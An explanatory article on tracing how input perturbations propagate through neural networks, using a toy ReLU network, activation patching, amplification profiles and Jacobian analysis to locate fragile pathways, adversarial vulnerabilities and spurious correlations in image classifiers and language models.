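# Tracing how input perturbations propagate through a neural network to find fragile pathways and spurious correlations

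## What it means to trace a perturbation through a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a training procedure sets using examples. The network takes an input encoded as numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and computes an output, such as a label or the next word. A perturbation is a change made to an input to see how the network responds. To trace it, a researcher runs the original and perturbed inputs (together, an input pair) through the same network and compares the two runs at each stage between input and output. Some changes fade along the way, while others grow until they change the output.

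Two kinds of failure motivate this work. The first is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly by searching for a change that makes the network get it wrong. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) defines it as an input x′ within a small distance ε of an input x, where the network classifies x correctly and x′ incorrectly. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a panda photograph that an image classifier labels as a monkey after changes too small for a person to see.

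A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it will do badly on photographs of cows on a beach. The cow's shape, by contrast, is a core feature, meaning evidence that bears on the correct answer wherever people use the network.

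### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network computes in layers of units, and each unit's value on a given input is called its activation. To compute an activation, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant, the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training sets the weights, and after that only the activations vary from one input to the next.

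One can draw all this as a graph, with units as the nodes and weights as the connections between them. A path is then one chain of connected units from an input to an output. Here is a graph with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(−x1 + 3·x2)

y = 3·h1 + 2·h2

Suppose x1 measures how cow-like the shape in a photograph is, x2 measures how grassy the background is, and y is the network's score for "cow". Shape is the core feature and background is the spurious one. A photograph with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5 gives h1 = ReLU(1.5) = 1.5 and h2 = ReLU(0.5) = 0.5, so y = 4.5 + 1 = 5.5.

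Both hidden units receive positive sums here, so ReLU changes nothing and the computation is just multiplication and addition. Multiplying out the brackets splits the score into four terms, one for each path.

| Path | Product of weights | Contribution to y | Change in y if x1 rises by 0.1 | Change in y if x2 rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → y | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| x2 → h1 → y | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
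| x1 → h2 → y | −1 × 2 = −2 | −2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| x2 → h2 → y | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 5.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The same accounting works for any ReLU network. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) writes the output as a sum over paths. Each path contributes its starting input times the product of its weights, or zero if any unit along it is at zero. A bias starts its own path, with a starting value of 1. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) calls a path active when all its units have positive values. The input therefore both supplies the values that travel along the paths and determines which paths are active.

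The last two columns of the table come from the gradient, which lists the output's rate of change with respect to each input. Multiplying the weights along each active path from x2 and adding the products gives the rate for x2, 3 + 6 = 9. For x1 the sum is 3 − 2 = 1. So a rise of 0.1 in x1 raises y by 0.1, while the same rise in x2 raises it by 0.9, of which 0.6 passes through h2. The response to shape (x1) is weak because the effects along its two paths partly cancel.

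A gradient is accurate only near the input where it was computed. If the grass disappears altogether (x2 = 0), the gradient predicts that y will fall by 4.5, to 1. The true value is 3, because h2 reaches zero at x2 = 1/3 and only h1 changes below that point.

If the network answers "cow" whenever y is above 5, lowering x2 from 0.5 to 0.44 brings y to 4.96 and flips the answer, which makes a toy adversarial example. x1 would have to fall by half to do the same. The spurious correlation also causes errors on other inputs. A cow on bare sand, at (1, 0), scores 3 and is labeled "not cow", while an empty meadow, at (0, 1), scores 9 and is labeled "cow".

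### Three questions about a route

Asking which pathway in a network is the important one combines three questions, which have different answers even in a network with two hidden units. Each is about a route, meaning a set of units and connections that someone claims carries a prediction or a perturbation.

At (1, 0.5), h1 contributes 4.5 of the score of 5.5 and h2 contributes 1. The smallest part of the network that roughly reproduces the score therefore includes h1 but not h2.

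A change in the background travels mainly through h2, which accounts for 0.6 of the 0.9. Removing h2 leaves y = 3·(x1 + x2), which still gives 82% of the original score but responds to grass a third as strongly as before, and no more strongly than to shape. An analyst who studied only this reduced network would see no special problem with grass. At this input, h2 contributes little to the score because its two paths, worth −2 and +3, nearly cancel. It still transmits much of a change in x2 because that change affects only one of the paths.

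Whether the cue at the start of the route is spurious depends on the task and on where people will use the network, so the arithmetic alone can't settle it. If x1 stood for background and x2 for shape, every number in the table would stay the same, but the large response would be to the evidence that ought to count. The same would be true if the labels stayed as they are and the task were to find pastures.

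In the toy network, the fragile route and the spurious cue coincide, but they don't have to. Cao and colleagues compared the units that mattered for the original panda photograph with those that mattered for the altered one. They traced the error partly to units that no longer detected the outline of the panda's ear, and partly to a false detection of a monkey's face. The route that started from the ear was fragile even though an ear is a good reason to call something a panda. Conversely, a network that relies on grass to recognize cows may be stable under small changes to the pixels and still misclassify cows on a beach.

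### Why nobody lists all the paths

With four paths, one can answer the first two questions by hand, but real networks have too many paths for that. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) gives a formula for fully connected networks with one output and hidden layers of equal width. The number of paths is the number of inputs times the width raised to the number of hidden layers, which for the small network is 2 × 2 = 4.

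Lebeurrier and colleagues counted the paths in several image classifiers by setting every weight to 1 and running the network once. Each path then contributes exactly 1, so the output is the number of paths. In the small network, with all weights and both inputs set to 1, h1 and h2 both equal 2 and y is 4, so there are four paths. A plain network with three hidden layers of 500 units, for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, has about 2 million weights and 3.84 trillion paths. ResNet-18, an image classifier with eighteen layers, has 2.24 × 10^53 paths, and the fifty-layer ResNet-50 has 2.64 × 10^136.

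Inactive units close some of these paths, but too many remain. If half the units in each hidden layer output zero, the plain network still has one path in eight, or 480 billion.

As with counting the paths, one forward run adds up their contributions without visiting each path, and one backward run computes the gradient in much the same way. Only the complete breakdown, path by path, is infeasible. Most methods for finding routes compromise by scoring units or connections, with each score combining all the paths that run through that unit or connection. Paths of opposite sign can therefore cancel within a single score, as they do at h2.

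### How a transformer differs

Most language models are transformers, and the picture of one layer replacing the last does not quite fit them. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. Each layer adds its results to the vectors that are already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the stream after any layer as a plain sum:

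residual stream = token embeddings + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

The token embeddings are the vectors that the model starts from. The attention outputs come from attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes attention weights over the positions it can draw on, combines information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the stream. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block is a small network much like the one above, applied to each position separately. The original transformer used ReLU in these blocks. Llama 3 and other recent models use smoother, gated functions, so the exact sum over open and closed paths no longer holds for them.

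This design affects how a perturbation travels. Suppose someone replaces one word in the middle of a question with a synonym, and each word is a single token. At first, only that position changes. MLP blocks can transform the change there, but only attention heads can carry it to the last position, where the model predicts the next token. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. A head can pass on a change because the content it copies differs between the two runs, or because its attention weights differ, so that it copies from another position. The second cannot happen in the toy network, because its connections have the same strength on every input.

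Because the stream is a sum, Elhage and colleagues could expand a transformer into end-to-end paths as well, which they did for models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. This method becomes impractical in deep models too, because there are too many paths. The number of chains of two heads grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of chains of three grows with the cube. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, which makes 144 heads but 9,504 chains of two. A path can pass through one of the 12 heads in each layer or skip the layer, so there are 13^12 paths, about 23 trillion, even without the MLP blocks.

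Researchers instead look for a circuit, which Barez and colleagues define as a subgraph of the model's computation whose parts jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. Researchers usually aim to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself. Its units can be single neurons, whole attention heads, or features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept a person can recognise.

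### What tracing adds to a score

The usual measure of robustness is accuracy under attack, the share of perturbed inputs that a network still gets right. This shows how often the network fails. Tracing a perturbation also shows where in the network the failure occurs, and so where a repair might be possible.

García-Carrasco and colleagues had GPT-2 Small complete three-letter acronyms and searched for words that made it get the third letter wrong. Words beginning with A or S were heavily over-represented among the failures. For both letters, the largest share of the error came from one of the model's 144 attention heads, which pushed the prediction towards Q. An accuracy score would have counted the errors without identifying that head. The researchers left the repair to future work.

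Not every failure can be located this precisely. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, reworded maths problems without changing their meaning. Llama-3-8B solved the original but failed the reworded version in 33.5% of pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 28.8%. Despite these similar failure rates, copying activations from the original run into the perturbed one at a particular layer corrected 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3 and none of 60 in Qwen. Targeted repairs worked only somewhat better where the failures could be located. The best of them recovered 12.2% of Llama-3's failures and 7.2% of Qwen's.

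The layers where damage appears may also be the wrong ones to repair. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) fed language models text with typing errors and similar noise. The layers where the noise changed activations most were not the layers where restoring the clean activations helped most. They then trained small add-on modules to repair the models, and these modules did the most harm on maths problems at the layers that these diagnostics had flagged.

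## Choosing the perturbation and the comparison input

In the toy network, a rise in x2 travels mainly through h2, while the larger effect of a rise in x1 travels through h1. Both cases use the same network and starting input, so the choice of perturbation alone determines which route an analyst finds. Comparing two runs can reveal only the parts of a network that respond to the difference between the inputs.

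In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate how the comparison input affects which parts of a model patching locates. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Pairing this prompt with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark and recall its location. Pairing it with an Italian translation locates the parts that handle the language, but may entirely miss those that recall the fact, because both runs can use the same parts to recall it.

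Researchers choose among five broad kinds of change.

| Perturbation | Question it answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | How does the network respond to a typical small change? | Rare directions in which a tiny change flips the output |
| Natural corruption, such as blur or typing errors | Does the network cope with the flaws of everyday inputs? | Deliberate attacks, and flaws left out of the test |
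| Adversarial search | Does any small change flip the output? | How often such a change would happen by accident |
| Meaning-preserving rewording | Does the answer depend on the wording? | Errors that occur under every wording |
| Adding, removing or swapping a suspected cue | Does the prediction rely on this cue? | Cues that nobody suspected |

### The part of a change that a layer ignores

The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to its effect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) show why in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, starting from a single linear layer. Such a layer turns n input numbers, x, into m output numbers, Ax + b, where A is the matrix of weights and b the biases. Adding a perturbation δ changes the output by

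A(x + δ) + b − (Ax + b) = Aδ

A perturbation δ has no effect, however large, if Aδ = 0. These perturbations make up the null space of A, which has n − rank(A) dimensions. For a trained layer with n inputs and m outputs, where m < n, that is usually n − m.

Any perturbation splits in exactly one way into a part inside the null space and a part at right angles to it. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space, then

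δ = UUᵀδ + (I − UUᵀ)δ

The layer turns the first part into zero, so its output depends only on the second. Chen and colleagues call the first part harmless and the second harmful, though "harmful" means only that the change gets through this layer. Later layers may still remove it.

At (1, 0.5), the toy network reduces to a single linear map, in which y changes by δ1 + 9·δ2. The null space is the set of multiples of (9, −1). A rise of 0.1 in x1 splits into (0.099, −0.011), which leaves y unchanged, and (0.001, 0.011), which produces the full 0.1 rise in y. An equal rise in x2 lies almost entirely in the direction that changes y most.

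This holds only while both hidden units stay above zero. If the input moves along (9, −1), y stays at 5.5 until x1 has risen by 0.375, when h2 reaches zero and further movement starts to raise the score. In nonlinear networks generally, a perturbation in the null space of the first linear layer is harmless for every input because it doesn't change that layer's output. Beyond the first layer, which perturbations are harmless can depend on the input. For example, when the sum entering a ReLU unit is negative, the unit's output stays at zero under any change that keeps the sum at or below zero. With some other functions, such as the sigmoid, any change in the sum changes the output.

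Many first layers have no null space either. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, might turn a 32 by 32 colour image into 64 maps of the same size. It then has 3,072 inputs and 65,536 outputs, so it generally passes on every change to some extent. The input direction that changes the layer's output least is the eigenvector of AᵀA with the smallest eigenvalue.

Chen and colleagues measured how far different perturbations moved the outputs of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At the smallest size they tried, an adversarial perturbation moved the outputs by 6.2 on average, and Gaussian noise moved them by 0.12. At 32 times that size, Gaussian noise moved them by 5.0, still less than the small adversarial perturbation did, and the least harmful perturbation moved them by 0.01. The effect of random noise also depends on its structure.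 In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026), noise confined to the subspace of the images typically lowered accuracy more slowly than independent pixel noise of equal energy, or than noise that shifted whole rows or columns.

### Why random noise is a poor stand-in for an attack

Suppose an image with n input dimensions lies at distance d from a flat decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. Moving the image in the n − 1 directions parallel to the boundary, which form a null space, doesn't change this distance. An attack perpendicular to the boundary needs length d to reach it. A random perturbation of length r spreads over all n directions, so it typically moves the image only about r/√n towards or away from the boundary, or about r/55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

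In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that in this setting the chance that a random perturbation changes the classification shrinks exponentially with n. They call this the paradox of apparent stability, because networks open to tiny adversarial changes often withstand much larger random ones. To test it, they attacked each image, then drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large as the smallest successful attack. The last three columns give the share of attackable images whose classification changed under at least one of the 2,000 perturbations.

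| Test images | Open to attack | Random, up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The first three rows are medians over two-class problems, each with its own network. The flat boundary explains the direction of these results but not their size. With a flat boundary, 2,000 tries at ten times the distance would flip about 3 CIFAR-10 images in 100,000, far below the observed 40.6%. Either real boundaries bend towards the image in other directions, or the attack missed a nearer point on the boundary. Still, an analyst who traced only random noise would rarely see the failure an attacker can produce at will. Training on large random noise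 did not fix the weakness and lowered accuracy considerably.

*Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) is an early comparison of how attacks and random noise affect a network's internal layers. Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues attacked photographs classified by VGG-16 and generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as each attack. For every convolutional layer, they drew a heatmap of the image areas that supported the prediction and compared it with the heatmap for the original photograph. Attacks shifted the heatmaps more than noise did, especially at the layers Block4_conv1 and Block5_conv1.

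They counted a layer as compromised if its heatmap moved further than the median shift under Gaussian noise. This threshold is low, since half the noisy images exceed it by definition. The shifts also did not grow steadily with the strength of the attack. Scaling the perturbation to a quarter of its size had about the same effect as doubling it. The general contrast is therefore more credible than the ranking of layers.

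Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in *A Few Large Shifts*, using twelve combinations of dataset and network. They divided the change at each layer by the change at the layer before, and used ordinary edits to set an upper bound for each ratio. At least one ratio exceeded its bound in 87.5% of attacked pairs, against 3.6% of pairs made by cropping, flipping or adding random noise. Some of that gap comes from the design, because ordinary edits set the bounds and a flip changes far more pixels than an attack needs to. The twelve combinations did not include VGG-16, so the finding about the two suspect layers remains isolated.

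Attacks can also differ in how many features they activate. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) counted the active features in a ResNet-18 using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary models that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. At the network's last stage, a one-step attack raised the count to only 1.02 times its level on clean inputs, while an attack that repeats many small steps raised it to 2.8 times.

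The route that an attack exploits may start from a core feature, as with the panda's ear. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged perturbations generated from 270 classifiers for the same image until recognizable shapes emerged, such as the outline of a shark. Applying only the part of the perturbation that covered the object cut the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, while applying only the background part cut it to between 60.6% and 69.0%. Averaging favours features that the classifiers share, though. When the perturbation came from a single network, another classifier did no better than chance at recognizing the object in it.

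### Changes to text

Random edits hurt language models, despite the results for images. One explanation is that a typing error replaces whole tokens, so it is not a small step in a random direction. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) offer another in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. They altered the format of prompts or added noise such as typing errors, and found that the edits pushed many outputs systematically in one direction, sometimes across the boundary between two answers, so the effects did not average out to zero. The experiments covered only tasks on which the edits had lowered accuracy by more than 1%, so they do not show how common the problem is.

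*Brittlebench* (2026) reports similar sensitivity in large commercial frontier models, with changes to surface form having the largest effect. Average accuracy can hide this sensitivity. In tests of *perturber* (2026), a tool for making such edits, one type of edit barely changed any model's accuracy on science questions but changed about fifty of each model's answers. Similar numbers of answers went from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct. Analysts therefore need to count changes in both directions.

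### Building the pairs

The perturbed input and the comparison input should differ in only one way. To test whether a classifier relies on grass to recognize cows, one would replace the grass with sand and leave the cow, the lighting and the framing unchanged. Edits to text can easily change more than intended. *Brittlebench* raises the possibility that a language model asked to paraphrase a question also standardizes its wording, which could make the question easier. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested synonyms and changes of syntax separately, and had the rewriting model list every word it replaced.

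*CircuitSteer* (2026) used multiple-choice prompts to look for the features behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When the comparison prompts came from Wikipedia or general web text, the features it found had no effect on the behaviour. The two sets of prompts differed in format as well as in sycophancy, and the method could not separate the two differences.

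For a study of fragility, the correct answer must also stay fixed, or a changed output might not be an error. The *perturber* experiments altered only the question, not the answer choices. Han and colleagues likewise discarded reworded arithmetic problems that had become ambiguous. To find where a model recalls a fact, however, the correct answer must change, as with the Colosseum and the Louvre. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the two uses in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for finding circuits. It swaps names to locate a circuit, and uses paraphrases and irrelevant extra sentences to test whether the circuit is robust. A search for a circuit needs a change in output to explain, so paraphrases that flip the output are useful for tracing.

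The perturbed input should also be one the network could plausibly receive. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) disrupted factual prompts in GPT-2 XL either by adding strong Gaussian noise to the vectors for the subject or by swapping the subject for a similar one. With noise, restoring the original activations helped most around layer 16, which suggested that the model recalls facts there, but this peak largely disappeared with swaps. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, noise made one attention head appear to hinder a task it normally helps with. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps because noise may break the mechanism under study by feeding it values it never normally receives. The same concern applies to blanking out a cue in a photograph and to the choice of ablation value discussed later.

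Pairs whose output does not flip serve as controls. If a unit changes just as much in those pairs as in the ones that flip, its change does not explain the failure. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) used another kind of control to study how a protein model fills in a missing amino acid using a second copy of the same segment. Corrupting that copy hurt the predictions much more than corrupting an unrelated stretch at the same distance. To find the circuit, however, the paper kept only pairs whose prediction changed, which strengthens the signal but leaves no unflipped pairs to serve as controls.

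Even well-made input pairs can produce different circuits. Pomerants and colleagues built circuits for a protein task from four kinds of corruption and found that they shared a core, although some were larger than others. But *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that models use different circuits for the same task when the prompt template changes, so it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. The protein task has one obvious source for the answer, which may explain why its circuits agreed more. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with narrow changes to find out what each component tracks, then using varied prompts to confirm the whole circuit.

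### A faulty pair

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an irrelevant adjective disturbs a network's recall of a fact. The two inputs below are plausible, differ by one word and have the same correct answer. For simplicity, each word is treated as one token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The | Colosseum | is | in | |
| Perturbed | The | old | Colosseum | is | in |

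The extra word shifts every token after it. At position 4, the comparison pairs "in" with "is", and the units that respond to that difference appear to carry the perturbation. The fault is already visible in the token embeddings, which differ at every position from the second onwards, whereas in a sound pair with one replaced token they would differ at only one. The perturbation then seems to spread through the whole network, even if the model answers "Rome" both times.

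Comparing "The old Colosseum is in" with "The new Colosseum is in" would avoid the shift in token positions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) likewise keeps the number of tokens equal in every pair, and CircuitKIT by default discards pairs that do not line up. Where lengths have to differ, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) proposes matching spans of text that play the same role, so that the landmark in one input lines up with the landmark in the other wherever each appears.

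## Measuring how a change grows from layer to layer

Given a sound pair of inputs, an analyst runs both through the network, records the activations at every layer, and subtracts one set from the other. The size of the difference at each layer is usually its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all the units in the layer. Plotting this size against depth gives an amplification profile. The amplification factor is the size of the change at one layer divided by its size at an earlier layer or at the input. Researchers have built scores for language models from such ratios, including the Cascading Amplification Index discussed later.

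Here are two equal steps through the toy network, both starting from (1, 0.5).

| | x1 rises by 0.1 | x2 rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in (h1, h2) | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, 0.3) |
| Size of that change | 0.141 | 0.316 |
| Amplification factor, input to hidden layer | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Change in y | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Amplification factor, input to output | 1 | 9 |
| Relative change at input, hidden layer, output | 8.9%, 8.9%, 1.8% | 8.9%, 20%, 16.4% |

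As before, the effects of the step in x1 partly cancel at the output, while those of the step in x2 add up.

Raw sizes are hard to compare across layers because layers differ in their number of units and in the typical size of their activations. A common remedy is to divide each change by the size of the original activations, as in the last row of the table. This can alter the shape of the profile. For example, between the hidden layer and the output, the change caused by x2 nearly triples in raw size but falls from 20% to 16.4% of the size of the original activations.

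Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, ignores their length. At the toy network's output it is zero for any change that keeps y positive. Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for Well-Known CNNs*, found the same discrepancy between Euclidean and cosine distance in real classifiers. They attacked images, cleaned them with a denoising model and compared the cleaned images with the originals in five networks. In most cases the Euclidean distance rose sharply in the final layer, while the cosine distance fluctuated and then vanished there. A layer-by-layer profile therefore means little unless the reader knows which distance it uses.

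### From one direction to all of them

An input pair tests a single direction of change. To describe what happens to every small change, one computes the Jacobian of a layer, a matrix of derivatives with one row for each unit in the layer and one column for each input. In a fully connected network it is a product,

J = DₗWₗ ··· D₂W₂D₁W₁

where each W holds the weights of a layer and each D holds the slopes of its units' nonlinear functions. For ReLU, a slope is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. At (1, 0.5), the Jacobian of the toy network's hidden layer has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 3). Multiplying it by a small input change gives the change in h1 and h2.

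The singular values of the Jacobian J are the factors by which it amplifies small changes along a set of perpendicular input directions. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, and the largest is the maximum factor by which any small change can grow. For the hidden layer they are 3.24 and 1.24, and the larger corresponds to the direction (−0.23, 0.97), meaning more grass and slightly less cow. For the output, the Jacobian is the gradient (1, 9), whose only singular value is √82 ≈ 9.06, in the direction (0.11, 0.99). The input change that most affects the hidden layer is therefore different from the one that most affects the score.

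Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, express the growth as a rate per layer, borrowing a quantity from the study of chaotic systems:

λ = (1/ℓ) · log(|change at layer ℓ| / |change at input|)

The change grows on average when λ is positive and shrinks when it is negative. With the output counted as layer 2, the step in x1 has an exponent of 0.35 at the hidden layer and 0 at the output, while the step in x2 has exponents of 1.15 and 1.10. An exponent of 1.10 means that the change triples per layer on average. Replacing the ratio with the largest singular value gives the maximal exponent, which is also 1.10 here because the step in x2 is very close to the worst direction.

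Physicists define Lyapunov exponents over infinite time. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that a transformer has only 6 to about 100 layers, so only the finite-time version applies. Its value depends on the input, which makes it useful for finding fragile inputs.

### Order, chaos and the boundary between them

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, and in very wide networks the growth of a change then follows a simple law. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, set out the theory for fully connected layers. Let C be the variance of the weights multiplied by the number of connections into each unit. When two nearby inputs of equal length pass through a layer, the squared distance between them changes on average by the factor

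χ = C · (average squared slope of the units)

If χ is below 1, nearby inputs become harder to tell apart with depth, which physicists call order. If χ is above 1, they move apart exponentially with depth, which is called chaos. The point χ = 1 is called the edge of chaos.

With ReLU, half the units have slope 1 and half have slope 0, so χ = C/2 and the boundary lies at C = 2. Over 50 layers, a change grows about elevenfold if C = 2.2 and shrinks to about a fourteenth if C = 1.8. In a ReLU network without biases, however, the activations grow or shrink by the same factor, so the relative change stays the same. Chaos is more serious with a function such as tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1, because a growing difference can become as large as the activations.

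Designers choose initial weights near the boundary because the error signals that adjust the weights during training travel backwards through the same matrices, and they vanish or explode along with the forward changes. The theory does not describe the trained network, though. Storm and colleagues started networks slightly below, at and slightly above the boundary. In all three cases, training moved the distribution of maximal exponents until it centred on zero, with some inputs above and others below. Changes can therefore grow rapidly for some inputs even when the average exponent is near zero.

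In Pythia, a family of open language models, Farid found that training made each layer stretch changes more, but made the stretched directions of consecutive layers less aligned. In the toy network, the hidden layer stretches changes by up to 3.24 and the output weights by up to 3.61. These would multiply to 11.7 if the two directions lined up, but the true maximum is 9.06. Multiplying the maximums of single layers can therefore overstate the growth through the whole network, and this gap also affects the worst-case bounds in the next section.

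But networks can be fragile even before training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that random convolutional networks with d input dimensions have adversarial examples at a distance of order |x|/√d from an input x, and that a single gradient step can find them.

### Ridges between the classes

Storm and colleagues first examined where trained networks amplify changes using 40,000 points in a plane, labelled by whether they fell inside or outside a circle. They trained tanh networks of various widths and depths to at least 98% accuracy, then computed the maximal exponent across the plane. In narrow, deep networks, high values formed a ridge along the boundary between the two classes, and the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to that boundary.

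A network that classifies well produces such a ridge because it has to magnify the small gap between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the circle to give them clearly different outputs. As Storm and colleagues added layers, the total amplification on the ridge grew until it was large enough to separate neighbouring points of opposite classes, then levelled off. High amplification at a boundary is therefore not a defect in itself, but it becomes a problem when the boundary runs close to inputs that clearly belong to one class.

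The same pattern appeared in a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Exponents were small or negative in the middle of the clusters of images that the network assigned to each digit, and larger between clusters. Test images with larger exponents had higher error rates, and an ensemble of ten networks gave less certain predictions for them. When the researchers gradually changed a 9 until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose towards the boundary between the two classes and fell again beyond it.

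These ridges faded as the networks became wider. A wide layer can place the inputs in so many dimensions that the output weights separate them without strong stretching anywhere. In the circle problem, wide networks classified well even when the hidden weights stayed random. A map of exponents may therefore fail to show the boundary in most networks in use, which are much wider than 20 units.

### Profiles of image classifiers

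*Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) was an early attempt to track how a perturbation spreads through a network. Vargas and Su searched for a single pixel whose alteration would make a ResNet misclassify a CIFAR-10 photograph. For each position in a convolutional layer, they took the largest difference the altered pixel caused across the layer's feature maps, and they plotted these values as a "propagation map". In one successful attack, the change began at a single point and by the last layer strongly affected more than a quarter of the map.

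The attack worked in 318 of 1,000 trials. In some of the 682 failures, the change faded to almost nothing. But in a photograph of a horse, a failed change spread at least as strongly as the successful one and cut the network's confidence from 99% to 52%. A failed change in a photograph of an aeroplane also spread strongly, but confidence fell by only one percentage point. On average, successful and failed changes had very similar strengths at each layer. The maps showed how a local change becomes global, but not which changes would succeed.

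*The Shape of Noise* (2026) applies layer-by-layer profiles to everyday corruptions. Its Perturbation Evaluation Framework shows which layers amplify or suppress a corruption, and the patterns differ between architectures. The experiments also included injecting perturbations directly into intermediate layers and using the profiles to guide attempts to stabilise a network.

Injecting a change directly into a layer shows how the rest of the network responds to it, regardless of how much change the layer would receive from the input. In the toy network, adding 0.1 to h1 raises y by 0.3 and adding 0.1 to h2 raises it by 0.2, so y is more sensitive to an injected change in h1. But a change in x2 affects y twice as much through h2 as through h1, because it triples on its way into h2. An analyst needs to measure both injected changes and changes that start at the input to tell whether a layer creates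 a large change or merely passes it on.

### What amplifies and damps a change in a transformer

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) computed Jacobians for each kind of component in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and got qualitatively the same results.

In the MLP blocks, the largest singular value exceeded 1 at every layer. The researchers also computed the average squared growth of a change in a random direction, which is the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries divided by the number of dimensions (12/2 = 6 for the toy network's hidden layer). This average exceeded 1 everywhere except in the first few layers and rose towards the end of the network. MLP blocks thus amplify most changes, as well as the worst ones.

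An attention head, as explained earlier, can pass on a change through the content it copies or through its attention weights. If X holds the vectors at all positions, A the attention weights and W the matrix that determines what the head copies, the head's output changes by

δY = (δA)XW + A(δX)W

The second term covers the content. It only averages the incoming changes, because each row of A sums to 1, so it can't amplify them beyond what W does. The first term covers the attention weights and depends on the whole text. It would be zero if every position attended to just one token, but in these models attention stayed fairly spread out. The largest singular value for attention over the whole sequence exceeded 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

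Normalisation works against this growth. Root-mean-square normalisation divides a vector x by the typical size s of its entries, and its Jacobian is

J = (1/s) · (I − xxᵀ/|x|²)

The bracket removes any part of a change that points along x, and the factor 1/s rescales the rest. For x = (3, 4), s is 3.54, so a change of 0.1 along x disappears and a perpendicular change of 0.1 shrinks to 0.028. For x = (0.3, 0.4), the same perpendicular change grows to 0.28. Normalisation therefore damps changes when earlier layers have made the activations large, but can amplify them when the activations are small.

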